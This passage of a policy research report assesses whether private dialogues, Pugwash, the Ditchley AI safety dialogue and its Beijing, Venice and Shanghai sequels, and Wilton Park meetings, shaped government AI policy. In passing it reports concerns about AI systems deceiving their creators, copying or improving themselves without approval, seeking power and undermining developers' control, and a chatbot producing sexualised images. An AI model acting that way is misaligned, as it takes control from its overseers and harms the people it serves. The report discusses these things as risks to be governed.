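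Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement with the United States, and American officials argued against missile defence to them directly. They may also have concluded that the technology would never work, so they would lose almost nothing by limiting it. If so, they would probably have signed without the scientists. But if they still had hopes for missile defence, the scientists' argument may well have been decisive. The surviving evidence does not show which they believed.

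In a review of the Chinese case, Lodovica Clavarino points out that a regime can influence a network of scientists as well as be influenced by it. American participants at times kept in close touch with the White House, and in the early 1960s the State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. When a guest's idea later becomes government policy, an investigator therefore has to ask whether the guest first got the idea from the government.

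Historians differ on how much influence Pugwash had. Kraft and colleagues say it arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, but they call its achievements "difficult to assess", partly because many records remain classified. Insiders wrote several of the existing accounts. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, says the privacy of the conferences also hinders research. According to the EA Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, that review nevertheless found "relatively strong evidence" that Pugwash played a key role in both the 1963 and 1972 treaties. The black boxes alone would not justify that much confidence about the 1963 treaty. In the case of the 1972 treaty, the meetings very likely changed some Soviet scientists' minds and quite possibly changed what the Soviet government agreed to.

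Even the well-studied case of Pugwash took decades and the opening of archives to assess. It is also an unusually favourable case, since people study Pugwash because it seems to have worked. The scientists met repeatedly over many years, when they had hardly any other way to talk. AI researchers in rival countries can read each other's papers and meet at technical conferences, so a good argument is more likely to reach them without a private residential meeting.

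### What AI safety dialogues might do

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published the guide by Guest and colleagues on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The guide focuses on talks about catastrophic risks and offers advice rather than an evaluation. Guest and colleagues acknowledge they have limited experience of such dialogues.

They see two main benefits. Participants may understand the dangers better and make better decisions at work, and the talks may help lead to formal cooperation, such as a treaty. They expect much of the influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations, which also leaves the fewest traces. A public statement can instead show each country's experts that the other's are worried too. This might help prevent both sides from neglecting precautions because each assumes the other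 will.

The dialogues could also do harm. Guest and colleagues report that when they or people they know have described large-scale AI risks, some listeners have reacted by wanting their own group to build powerful AI faster. A survey limited to hoped-for results would miss this harmful influence. Participants may also lose standing at home for talking to a rival power, as some Pugwash scientists did. Guest and colleagues also compare leaks of technical knowledge with what would have happened anyway. They warn against exaggerating the danger, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it.

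Much of their advice is about keeping the talks credible to both sides. They recommend non-partisan funding, because Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States by taking money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics saw as sympathetic to communism. They suggest meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and inviting guests from other countries so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. They want discussion to resemble joint research more than bargaining, and suggest small working groups for when the full group is stuck. They also want guests who are well connected to the organisations the dialogue is meant to influence and willing to look beyond official positions. An English country house fits the advice on comfort and shared meals better than the advice on neutrality, since Britain is a close American ally.

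Guest and colleagues also propose discussion topics, including licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release and government tracking of large AI chip clusters. They cite a survey of 51 experts by Schuett and colleagues in which 98 per cent agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. The respondents seem to have been mostly Western, so a dialogue could usefully find out whether Chinese experts agreed. But such broad support makes influence very hard to detect. A government that endorsed testing before release in late 2023 could have got the idea from almost anyone in the field, so such a clause is much closer to the 60 per cent case than to the 5 per cent one.

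### How the hosts measure themselves

Wilton Park has more evidence of influence than Ditchley, partly because the government pressed it to produce some. In the UK government's *Public Body Review* (2024), an independent team recommended that the agency do more to demonstrate "discrete and tangible impacts", urgently update its theory of change (its account of how events lead to results), and set up a regular feedback loop with British policy teams and embassies after each event. Wilton Park hired staff for impact analysis in response.

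Wilton Park now surveys partners and participants 6, 12 and 24 months after an event and combines their ratings on several measures into an "impact score". The average for responses collected between April 2025 and January 2026 was 83 per cent, which is not the share of meetings that changed a policy. Wilton Park publishes no response rate alongside the score and no comparison with people who did not attend. Guests who saw nothing come of a meeting are probably less likely to answer a survey about it two years later.

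The benchmark is also weak. Wilton Park compares the score with an expected 70 per cent, taken from its own first-year average. In its table of performance targets, it lists the same 83 per cent as the result six months after an event, against a target of 50 per cent, but elsewhere the figure covers all three surveys. For the 13 events with results at all three points, the average was 75 per cent. Scores by theme ranged only from 82 to 86 per cent, with science and technology highest. Meetings on trade, faith, nuclear weapons and AI are unlikely to have all been almost equally influential, so the score may largely reflect how much people liked being there.

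Wilton Park writes that it knows it creates impact "because our partners and participants tell us we do". Some of their claims are specific enough to check. One participant reports that the FCDO commissioned a research project from them based on discussions at Wilton Park, and the department's files should show whether this is true. Another says that recommendations from the summary of a February 2025 interfaith meeting were "picked up in the Rome Communiqué" that June. Anyone with both texts can compare them. But Wilton Park also ran a closed session at the Rome conference, so that follow-up may have mattered as much as the original meeting.

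The agency says it also uses contribution analysis, in which evaluators set out how a programme is supposed to have caused a result and test that account against other explanations. Publishing one analysis in full would be more useful than publishing more testimonials, especially if it covered a meeting that achieved little.

The Ditchley Foundation's trustees are more modest about measurement. They wrote in their 2023/24 report that its benefits are "often difficult to quantify through short-term metrics" but that participants' feedback clearly attests to them. The feedback they printed is mostly praise for the experience. Mary Flanagan, a Dartmouth professor who attended the February 2024 conference on AI, work and education, wrote that "the possibility of impact is great at Ditchley", but gave no example. The trustees also reported that more than 600 people had attended online briefings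 after the year's conferences, which measures audience size. Ditchley knows which officials came to each meeting, so it could ask them a year later whether the meeting had changed any of their decisions.

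## The scientists' dialogue at Ditchley and the Bletchley summit, 2023

The influence of the International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park is easier to test than that of most private meetings. The dialogue ended on 20 October 2023, twelve days before the Bletchley summit opened, and its guests signed a public text that readers can compare with the summit's documents.

### Who met and what they asked for

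Four scientists convened the dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua, is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. FAR AI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, organised and facilitated the meeting, with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation as partners. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, FAR AI says one purpose was to "inform intergovernmental processes", so the organisers hoped to reach governments. Ditchley did not lead the project, however, and the later meetings in the series took place elsewhere.

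Nineteen people signed the statement, which appears in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Six worked in the United States, four in Britain, three in Canada and one in Switzerland. The nineteenth, Karine Perset of the OECD, signed without giving an employer. Nobody signed as a serving government official or as an employee of one of the companies building the largest models, so the signatories would have to persuade others to act. But Sana Khareghani had once run the British government's Office for AI, and Roger Grosse, listed as a Toronto professor, was also working at Anthropic that year.

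The signatories wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Independent auditors would check developers' information security and the safety of their models. Governments would define "red lines". If a system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. The signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

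The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In the English version, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese verb means "will". Under the Chinese wording, developers must also prove their case to obtain the regulator's approval, which is firmer than the English phrase about regulators' satisfaction. These differences may only be a translator's choices, but the Chinese signatories evidently did not tone the text down for readers at home.

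ITU dates the statement to the days of the meeting, but CHAI published it on 31 October, the day before the summit. Fynn Heide, who signed the statement and was its press contact, also co-wrote Guest and colleagues' guide to such dialogues, so the guide's favourable account of these meetings comes partly from an organiser.

### The statement beside the Bletchley texts

The UK government published several texts from the summit. All 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The other texts are Britain's accounts as chair, which bind nobody else. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables on 1 November, and *Safety Testing* (2023) gives the outcome of a smaller session the next day. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) covers both days.

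| Request at Ditchley | Declaration | Chair's statements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition that AI may pose an existential risk within decades | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models | Weaker |
| An international coordination process for advanced AI | A continuing global dialogue and a meeting in 2024 | Further summits hosted by South Korea and France | Partly matched |
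| A global network of safety research and governance institutions | Support for an international network of safety research | Partnerships between national AI safety institutes | Close match, without governance |
| Compulsory registration of powerful models | Nothing | Licensing among one roundtable's topics, but not in its conclusions | Missing |
| Monitoring of data centres and tracking of incidents | Nothing | Nothing | Missing |
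| Independent audits of safety and information security | Safety testing and evaluations, mainly a developer's responsibility | External evaluations before and after release, which governments would see were done | Weaker |
| Compulsory sharing of risk assessments with authorities | Encouragement of "context-appropriate transparency" | Pressure on developers to publish better safety policies | Weaker |
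| Red lines and rapid shutdown of every copy | Nothing | Suggestions about off-switches | Postponed |
| Proof to regulators that a system will not cross the red lines | A "particularly strong responsibility" on developers | Proof of safety before release, for discussion at later summits | Postponed |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | General support for research | Plans for public investment, without a figure | Figure missing |

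The two texts are most alike in their support for a research network. The scientists wanted "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions", and the countries resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". ("Frontier AI" was the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose models.) But governments often promise research networks when they cannot agree on rules, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the drafters had the scientists' text in mind.

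The governments mainly removed compulsion. They took every request that would have forced a company to do something and made it voluntary, put it on a list for later or dropped it. They also agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which has no equivalent in the Ditchley text. None of the summit's texts includes the one-third spending figure, which would have been the most useful clue to Ditchley's influence.

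The chair's summary of the Bletchley summit lists eight more ambitious subjects for future sessions. One is that in certain circumstances models "must be proven to be safe before they are deployed", which is close to what the Ditchley group wanted. Others include government testing of models early in training and an infallible off-switch for AI in uses such as critical infrastructure. At the roundtable on the role of scientists, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, participants thought that the burden of proof on safety should stay with the companies selling AI. Some of Ditchley's boldest proposals were therefore discussed at Bletchley, though Ditchley participants may not have been the ones who raised them.

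The summit went further than the scientists on at least one point. At the roundtable on losing control of AI, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, the possible measures included a pause in some aspects of frontier development, which the Ditchley signatories had not asked for. Radical ideas were evidently reaching the summit by other routes, which weakens the case for crediting the dialogue with the ideas that appeared in both places.

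The agreement on testing was probably the summit's most practical result. It was also the closest the summit came to an enforceable version of the scientists' proposals, but China, whose scientists had made the dialogue distinctive, was not part of it. On 2 November, ten countries, the European Union and Western AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accepted that external evaluations should take place before and after release and cover national security as well as safety.

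### When the government settled the summit's plans

The UK government announced the summit's five objectives on 4 September 2023, more than six weeks before the dialogue. They were a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research and a showcase for beneficial uses. The guests at Ditchley wanted progress on the first four, but their dialogue came too late to have put them on the agenda. The guests did not narrow the summit to frontier AI either, because the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from 25 September, had already left certain other risks to existing international processes and each country's own policies.

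Many of the invitations also went out early. *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*, a notice from the technology trade association techUK, reports that key countries and developers of frontier models had already received theirs when the objectives were published. The government planned for only about 100 participants and considered national security in choosing them, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. About 150 people came. Some of the extra places may have gone to individual scholars after the dialogue, but the public documents do not date each invitation.

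James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed China's invitation to the summit on 19 September, a month before Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley, so their meeting is unlikely to have influenced the decision. Hughes (2023) reported the confirmation that day in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. Cleverly argued, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, that Britain could not protect the public from AI's risks while excluding one of the leading countries in the technology.

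Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed on 26 October that China had accepted its invitation, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). China's own AI diplomacy explains the acceptance much better than the Ditchley dialogue does. On 18 October, the day the dialogue began, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for international cooperation and for AI to remain under human control. A government launching its own plan for world AI policy had good reason to attend the first big summit on the subject. The dialogue could also have had some influence, since it ended six days before Dowden's confirmation and a friendly report from Yao or Zhang could have reassured someone in Beijing.

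The invitation remained controversial in Britain. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published on 30 October, reports that the former prime minister Liz Truss had urged Rishi Sunak to reconsider it. The scientists' statement appeared the next day. Ministers had already decided to invite China, but the statement could have helped them defend that decision, because it showed eminent Chinese researchers taking the same dangers seriously.

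### The official preparations and other routes

The government also ran its own programme of preparatory events with six partners: the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, techUK, the British Standards Institution and the Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of this work, counts 24 events, most attended by ministers. One was a private roundtable on AI for the public good on 12 October. The British Academy (2023) describes it as one of four official events whose outcomes "aimed to feed directly into the Summit planning".

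Ditchley is not among the six partners, or among the four hosts of earlier discussions named in the chair's summary. Its absence means somewhat more than silence about a confidential meeting normally would, because the dialogue had been public since 31 October and the government was thanking other hosts by name. British officials may well have known about the dialogue and taken an interest in it, but it had no visible role in their preparations.

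One result of the summit did come after the dialogue and involved one of its convenors. On 2 November the government commissioned Bengio to chair a "State of the Science" report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. But Bengio was already advising the government, so he did not need the dialogue to get officials' attention. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, lists him on the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team set up to study such risks.

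The idea of the report also had other sources. Sunak proposed it in a speech on 26 October, according to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, a post on the LessWrong forum. In its summary of the 24 events, the government wrote that a synthesis of the world's evidence would be valuable and that Britain was well placed to lead one. It may have written that passage with the decision already in mind, since the summary was last updated five days after the speech. The Ditchley signatories had not asked for such a report. The report would make no policy recommendations under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), so Bengio could not use it to press for registration or red lines.

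*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues from the same month, called, like the Ditchley statement, for registration of frontier models and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety. Six of its 24 authors had signed the statement: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Dawn Song and Gillian Hadfield. Even if a government had adopted the one-third figure, the figure alone would not have shown whether it came from the meeting or the paper. Given the overlap, some of the statement's main demands probably did not originate in the discussions at Ditchley.

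If Ditchley affected the summit's agenda at all, its February 2023 conference on AI is a more plausible occasion than the October meeting. Participants in February talked at length about losing control of AI, months before the government published its objectives for the summit. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, had both attended Ditchley's AI conferences in December 2017 and February 2023. So had Rebecca Finlay, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. But Clifford and Hogarth were already technology investors who knew the field, so they may have learned nothing new there.

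The October dialogue could still have influenced the summit in smaller ways. Signatories could have spoken to officials in the twelve days before the summit, while negotiators were presumably still working on the Declaration. Yi Zeng chaired the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances, where participants noted that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. The Ditchley signatories had the same worry about open-source copies. Zeng may have raised it, but so may any other expert in the room, since it was a standard argument by then. Drafts of the Declaration from before and after 20 October would be better evidence than anything now public. From what is known, the dialogue did not set the agenda, secure China's invitation or change a government's position, and there is only a modest chance that it affected the Declaration's wording.

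### Beijing, Venice and Shanghai

The dialogue became a series of meetings. Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that supports the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Most of what is known about the meetings comes from the organisers' own accounts.

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the group. The scientists had asked for red lines at Ditchley without saying where they should be, and in Beijing they proposed five. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. This made the idea of red lines much easier to test, because a government could now say which of these it would prohibit.

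The signatories in Beijing also included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. No one in the Ditchley group had held a comparable company role.

The third meeting was in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank that provided the venue. The statement's three main proposals were international agreements to prepare for an AI emergency, a framework in which developers would give assurances of safety, and independent research on how to verify those assurances. Its headline description of AI safety as a "global public good" had already appeared in the Ditchley statement. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Ong Chen Hui, an official at Singapore's digital regulator, both signed. On the second day the scientists presented the text to a group of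 policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former Irish president.

People have already confused these meetings with official ones. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's own magazine, Noema, places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists a date on which the Venice statement was "enacted", although the scientists who issued it had no power to enact anything.

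The group's meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 focused on deception by AI systems. The group cited evidence that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' control. It called for compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that other countries could verify, and an international body to coordinate standards. Nearly two years after Ditchley, the participants were still asking for most of what they had first wanted, but they now had better evidence that the danger was real.

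The clearest effect of the series is on relationships among the scientists. Twelve of the 19 Ditchley signatories also signed the Beijing or Venice statement, and ten signed both, including all four from Chinese institutions. Guest and colleagues had argued that trust comes from meeting the same people repeatedly, and few private meetings on AI have such documented continuity. Some of these scientists would have met at technical conferences anyway, but probably not to agree on a joint text about shutting systems down.

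### Access to officials and signs of uptake

The scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and again in Shanghai. The organisers say the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines. The Chinese participants are well connected. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, both signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Xue sits on an expert committee on AI governance under China's science ministry, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that attended the Bletchley summit.

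Such access means that the arguments reached people who could act on them, which is more than most hosts can demonstrate, but it does not show that those people changed their minds. Officials often express enthusiasm for visitors' proposals out of politeness, and these officials had little reason to argue with Turing Award winners about preventing catastrophe. Governments may also have influenced the scientists, as sometimes happened in the Pugwash meetings. Xi's initiative had called for human control of AI before the Ditchley statement was public. Chinese participants who repeated this message may have been following policy, or may have helped to prepare it earlier in their other roles.

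Concordia AI notes that China already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, although these rules were not aimed at the dangers of frontier models. If China later extended registration to such models, the signatories could credit their October 2023 statement, but regulators would only have been extending a policy they had already chosen.

The best candidate for uptake of the dialogue's ideas is a promise by Zhipu AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu and fifteen other developers promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier, and Zhipu was the only company from mainland China in the original group, so the statement may have influenced its decision. But participants at Bletchley had discussed risk thresholds in November 2023, before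 the Beijing statement, and a Chinese company hoping to sell abroad had commercial reasons to join. The promise was also weaker than a red line, since each company could choose its own thresholds. An account from Zhang of why Zhipu signed would be better evidence than the dates.

Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. In May 2026 Singapore organised its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives the aim as increasing public and private investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with AI's capabilities, much as the scientists at Ditchley had wanted. The people it lists include researchers from Fudan University and Huawei. Lam may have carried ideas from the dialogues into this official project, but Singapore has long sought a role between the United States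 and China and could have started such an exchange on its own.

There is less evidence that the United Nations took up the group's ideas. Bengio has served on its scientific advisory board and Zeng on its high-level body on AI, so both could put their views to it directly, but they were probably appointed for their standing as scientists. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, which somewhat resemble the coordination process the Ditchley group wanted. But dozens of governments and organisations had asked for something similar, and no public text appears to credit the scientists' dialogues for either one.

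The US and Chinese governments have now followed the scientists in agreeing to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. AI came up again when Xi visited the White House that September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*. The former American officials whom Chow cites value the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and weaknesses, which is a different aim from treating safety as a global public good. Relations were still not easy in July 2026, when Brookings published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

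If either government uses the official talks to propose a ban on AI that copies itself without permission, historians of the dialogues may be able to learn from the negotiators' papers whether the idea came from the Beijing statement, from one of its signatories advising a ministry, or from a laboratory that had seen a model copy itself.

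## Wilton Park and the British government's positions on AI

The scientists at Ditchley were trying to reach governments from outside. At Wilton Park the government is usually involved from the start, because it is an FCDO agency and ministries commission many of its meetings. If a later policy matches what the guests wanted, the guests may have convinced officials, or officials may have chosen the subject and the guests to suit a policy they were already planning.

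### Consulting and persuading

A government can use a meeting to consult, by finding out what other people know or want on a question it has not settled, or to persuade, by winning support for a position it already has or getting the guests to act on it. Many meetings probably do both. In its advance notice for the April 2026 meeting on childhood and AI, Wilton Park promised to bring in children's perspectives, which is consulting, and to "motivate" participants to develop and use AI responsibly, which is persuading.

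If a consultation influenced the government, an outsider should be able to find a question that was open beforehand and a decision that moved closer to what the guests said. The clearest case would be a decision that departed from the department's earlier plans. If the government instead persuaded its guests, its own position stays the same and theirs change. For example, a company might change a product, or a foreign ministry might adopt a British idea. The most useful evidence is therefore whatever the department wrote before the guests arrived. A sincere consultation can also change nothing, since officials may listen and still disagree.

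Wilton Park's staff sometimes argue the government's case. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Rich Roberts, a programme director, wrote on Wilton Park's website that Britain was "well placed to be a leader in responsible AI innovation". He described Britain's proposed rules as a pragmatic middle way between those of the United States and the European Union. Roberts set out the arguments for and against pausing AI development, but he clearly preferred Britain's rules to the others.

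### The workshops on Britain's AI strategy

The workshops that RUSI ran with Wilton Park, with support from GCHQ and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, were unusual because the main guests were senior officials. RUSI gives no dates for the workshops. Its project page is probably from 2021, since it mentions a government AI plan due "this year", and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published its *National AI Strategy* (2021) that September.

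The first aim was for officials working on AI in different policy areas to share what they had learned. The other aims were to work out how to combine existing guidance on AI into one strategy for the whole public sector, and to consider how AI could make Britain more resilient and contribute to security in Europe and the North Atlantic. RUSI's page has no findings or recommendations from the discussions, but RUSI claims there that the series "is likely to have played a part in the timing and formulation" of the government's plan.

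That is plausible, because some of the officials may have gone on to write or approve the strategy. But the strategy is much broader than the workshops, which dealt largely with how government itself should develop and use AI. It is a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower", and its first part covers skills, research and access to data. Both involved bringing policy together in one plan, as any national strategy does. RUSI's list of aims contains no unusual proposal or number to look for in the strategy, and checking the claim about timing would require the workshops' dates.

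Many other people were advising the government on the strategy. Westminster Forum Projects' *Future for AI* says that the AI Council, an advisory group, had published a roadmap with recommendations earlier in 2021, and that the public research funder UKRI had reviewed AI's potential. Westminster Forum Projects also timed a conference to feed into the strategy, with speakers including Sana Khareghani, then head of the government's Office for AI.

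The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, one of the workshops' supporters, had an even more direct route. Its *Two year review* reports that the centre's team was working closely with the Office for AI on the strategy. Any of the centre's ideas that reached the final text could have done so through that work, without the workshops.

The influence of RUSI's published research is easier to trace. A researcher's entry in Northumbria University's *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'* records that GCHQ's February 2021 report on the ethics of AI drew on a paper written with RUSI the year before. Public documents don't show whether the workshops affected the strategy. Comparing a list of the officials who attended with a list of those who drafted the strategy would be a first step towards finding out.

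### Childhood and AI, April 2026

The meeting on childhood and AI is easier to test, because ministers discussed it in Parliament both before and after. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, was asked how the government would include children's perspectives in its policy on generative AI. According to Parallel Parliament, his answer only described the coming event at Wilton Park. In April, according to the same site, another minister told the House of Lords that the event was part of a "National Conversation" about children's wellbeing online. Ministers therefore presented the meeting as consultation.

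The formal consultation ran from March to May 2026, according to the UK government's *Growing up in the online world*, so officials could still have used what they heard at Wilton Park from 20 to 22 April. But the government was already considering restrictions on AI chatbot features before the meeting. Its announcement opening the consultation, *Landmark consultation seeks views on major measures to protect children*, lists them among the options, along with a social media ban and overnight curfews.

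The main message in Wilton Park's report is that Britain should not "sleepwalk" into the AI revolution and should put children's rights and protection first. Participants discussed deepfake sexual abuse material and children who turn to chatbots for help with their mental health. They heard that counselling sessions relating to AI at the helpline Childline had risen by 200 per cent.

Participants disagreed about regulation. Some wanted binding rules urgently, and the report notes that the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, took four years to pass. Others feared that new rules would stifle competition or drive companies overseas. The technology companies were more positive about AI than the young people, who distrusted the companies, politicians and the education system. The young people also said that when organisations consulted them, their participation often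 felt tokenistic and the same individuals kept getting invited. They asked for proper follow-up meetings.

*Next Steps* (Dunn, 2026) lists the four proposals the meeting ended with, including the youth AI safety institute. The full report contains many more suggestions, from a year-long study of AI use in schools to compulsory safety testing of AI products before young people can use them.

### What the government has announced since

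On 29 May, five weeks after the meeting, Britain and the other G7 countries agreed on principles for protecting children online. The principles cover the risks of AI chatbots, according to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online*. On 15 June the government announced that it would stop social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. The announcement, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a partner in the April meeting.

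The full response to the consultation, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world: government response* (2026), followed in July. In it, ministers promised to require chatbots to introduce regular breaks for under-18s and to act on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice. They had announced in June that chatbots would not be able to offer children sexual role-play.

Responsibility for online safety then moved to DCMS. On 8 September its secretary of state, Lisa Nandy, promised a law requiring large technology platforms to build protections into devices to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). On 8 December the department opened a further consultation on bringing more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, according to its *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

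Several of these measures resemble suggestions made in April, but each resemblance has another likely explanation.

| April suggestion | Later official step | Reason to doubt the link |
|---|---|---|
| British principles on AI and children | G7 principles on children online | Several governments agreed on them, and they are not specifically about AI |
| A representative youth forum | A promise of "ongoing structured involvement" for young people | The July response creates no forum, and young people had asked for lasting involvement in the government's own research |
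| A youth AI safety institute | None in the July response | A charity that supported the meeting launched one itself |
| Safety measures on devices and blocking of harmful material | A promised law on device-level protections | The aim goes back to an action plan from December 2025 |
| Binding regulation of AI | Compulsory chatbot breaks, and a consultation on extending the Online Safety Act | Chatbot restrictions were in the March consultation |
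| Education that prepares children for AI | Lessons on AI and deepfakes from September 2026 | The government had already published a plan for media literacy |

The more unusual proposals, which would be better evidence, do not match. Participants in April suggested a network of young advocates called Youth TechNet, a named person responsible for children's safety at each technology company, a kite mark for child-friendly AI, and a plug-in that would flag harmful social media content to the government. None of these appears in the July response. Wilton Park's report includes neither a social media ban for under-16s nor compulsory breaks, the most specific new rule for chatbots in that response.

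The July response does not mention Wilton Park either. This is fairly weak evidence that the meeting had no influence, because it was a small part of a very large exercise. DSIT counts more than 116,000 responses, 14,000 of them from children and young people, and more than 100 events that ministers and officials attended. It names the cities and towns where it held seven youth discussions of its own. Officials probably heard the ideas raised at Wilton Park from several other sources too.

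Formal submissions left a clearer record. The July response cites the NSPCC, a partner in the April meeting, as arguing that banning VPNs, which can hide a user's location, would remove useful privacy protections without making children much safer. The government decided not to ban VPNs or set an age limit for them. Other organisations raised similar concerns, so the NSPCC may not have changed the outcome.

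In May an MP asked Narayan the same question about children's perspectives that he had answered in January. He replied that the Wilton Park event had "reinforced the need to involve them in future policy development", according to Parallel Parliament. The government had already given that need as its reason for supporting the event, so his answer is good evidence that ministers held the same belief afterwards, perhaps more firmly.

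### Where the idea of a youth institute came from

One of the meeting's supporters probably influenced its suggestion of a youth AI safety institute. Common Sense Media, the American non-profit that supported the April meeting, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May, thirteen days after the meeting ended (Common Sense Media, 2026). The institute tests AI products that children use and publishes the results. Its annual budget is $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026).

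An institute of that size takes longer than thirteen days to set up, so Common Sense Media must have been planning it before the meeting. By the time Wilton Park published the suggestion in July, an institute with almost the same name had existed for two months. Perhaps someone from Common Sense Media described the plan and other participants liked it, or somebody wanted a British equivalent. The report separately suggests a new British institute to set global standards for AI that supports children's development. If the government creates a youth AI safety institute, Common Sense Media will deserve more credit for the idea than the meeting will.

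### Was the government consulting or persuading?

The best evidence that the government was consulting would be a record of the questions it wanted answered. The UK government's *Expert Panel for Growing up in the Online World* (2026) records that officials asked the expert panel advising on the same consultation how well restrictions based on age, features or time work, and how they would affect vulnerable groups. Wilton Park's report describes what participants said in April but not which questions the department still regarded as open.

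In the children's part of the consultation, 34 per cent of respondents opposed age restrictions and 47 per cent wanted under-16s to have access to some platforms. The government considered these views but still went ahead with the ban. Its plans for involving young people in future include hearing their views on the detailed rules, explaining why it acted and correcting myths about the ban. The last two activities are persuasion, and DSIT describes them openly.

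The meeting may also have been meant to persuade the technology companies, but the report records no new promise from any of them. Ministers had more success with direct pressure. In June they gave the industry three months to explain how it would stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images. Officials then worked with senior leaders and engineers at Apple and Google. According to Hansard, Nandy told MPs that both companies had made "significant commitments" but these did not match the scale of the problem. She offered to reconsider whether a law was necessary if the companies solved the problem first.

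The December consultation has a more immediate cause than the April meeting. The regulator Ofcom had begun investigating the social network X over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok. DCMS explains that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone version of Grok in the same way, because the Online Safety Act did not cover it. Another law had already given ministers the power to close this gap.

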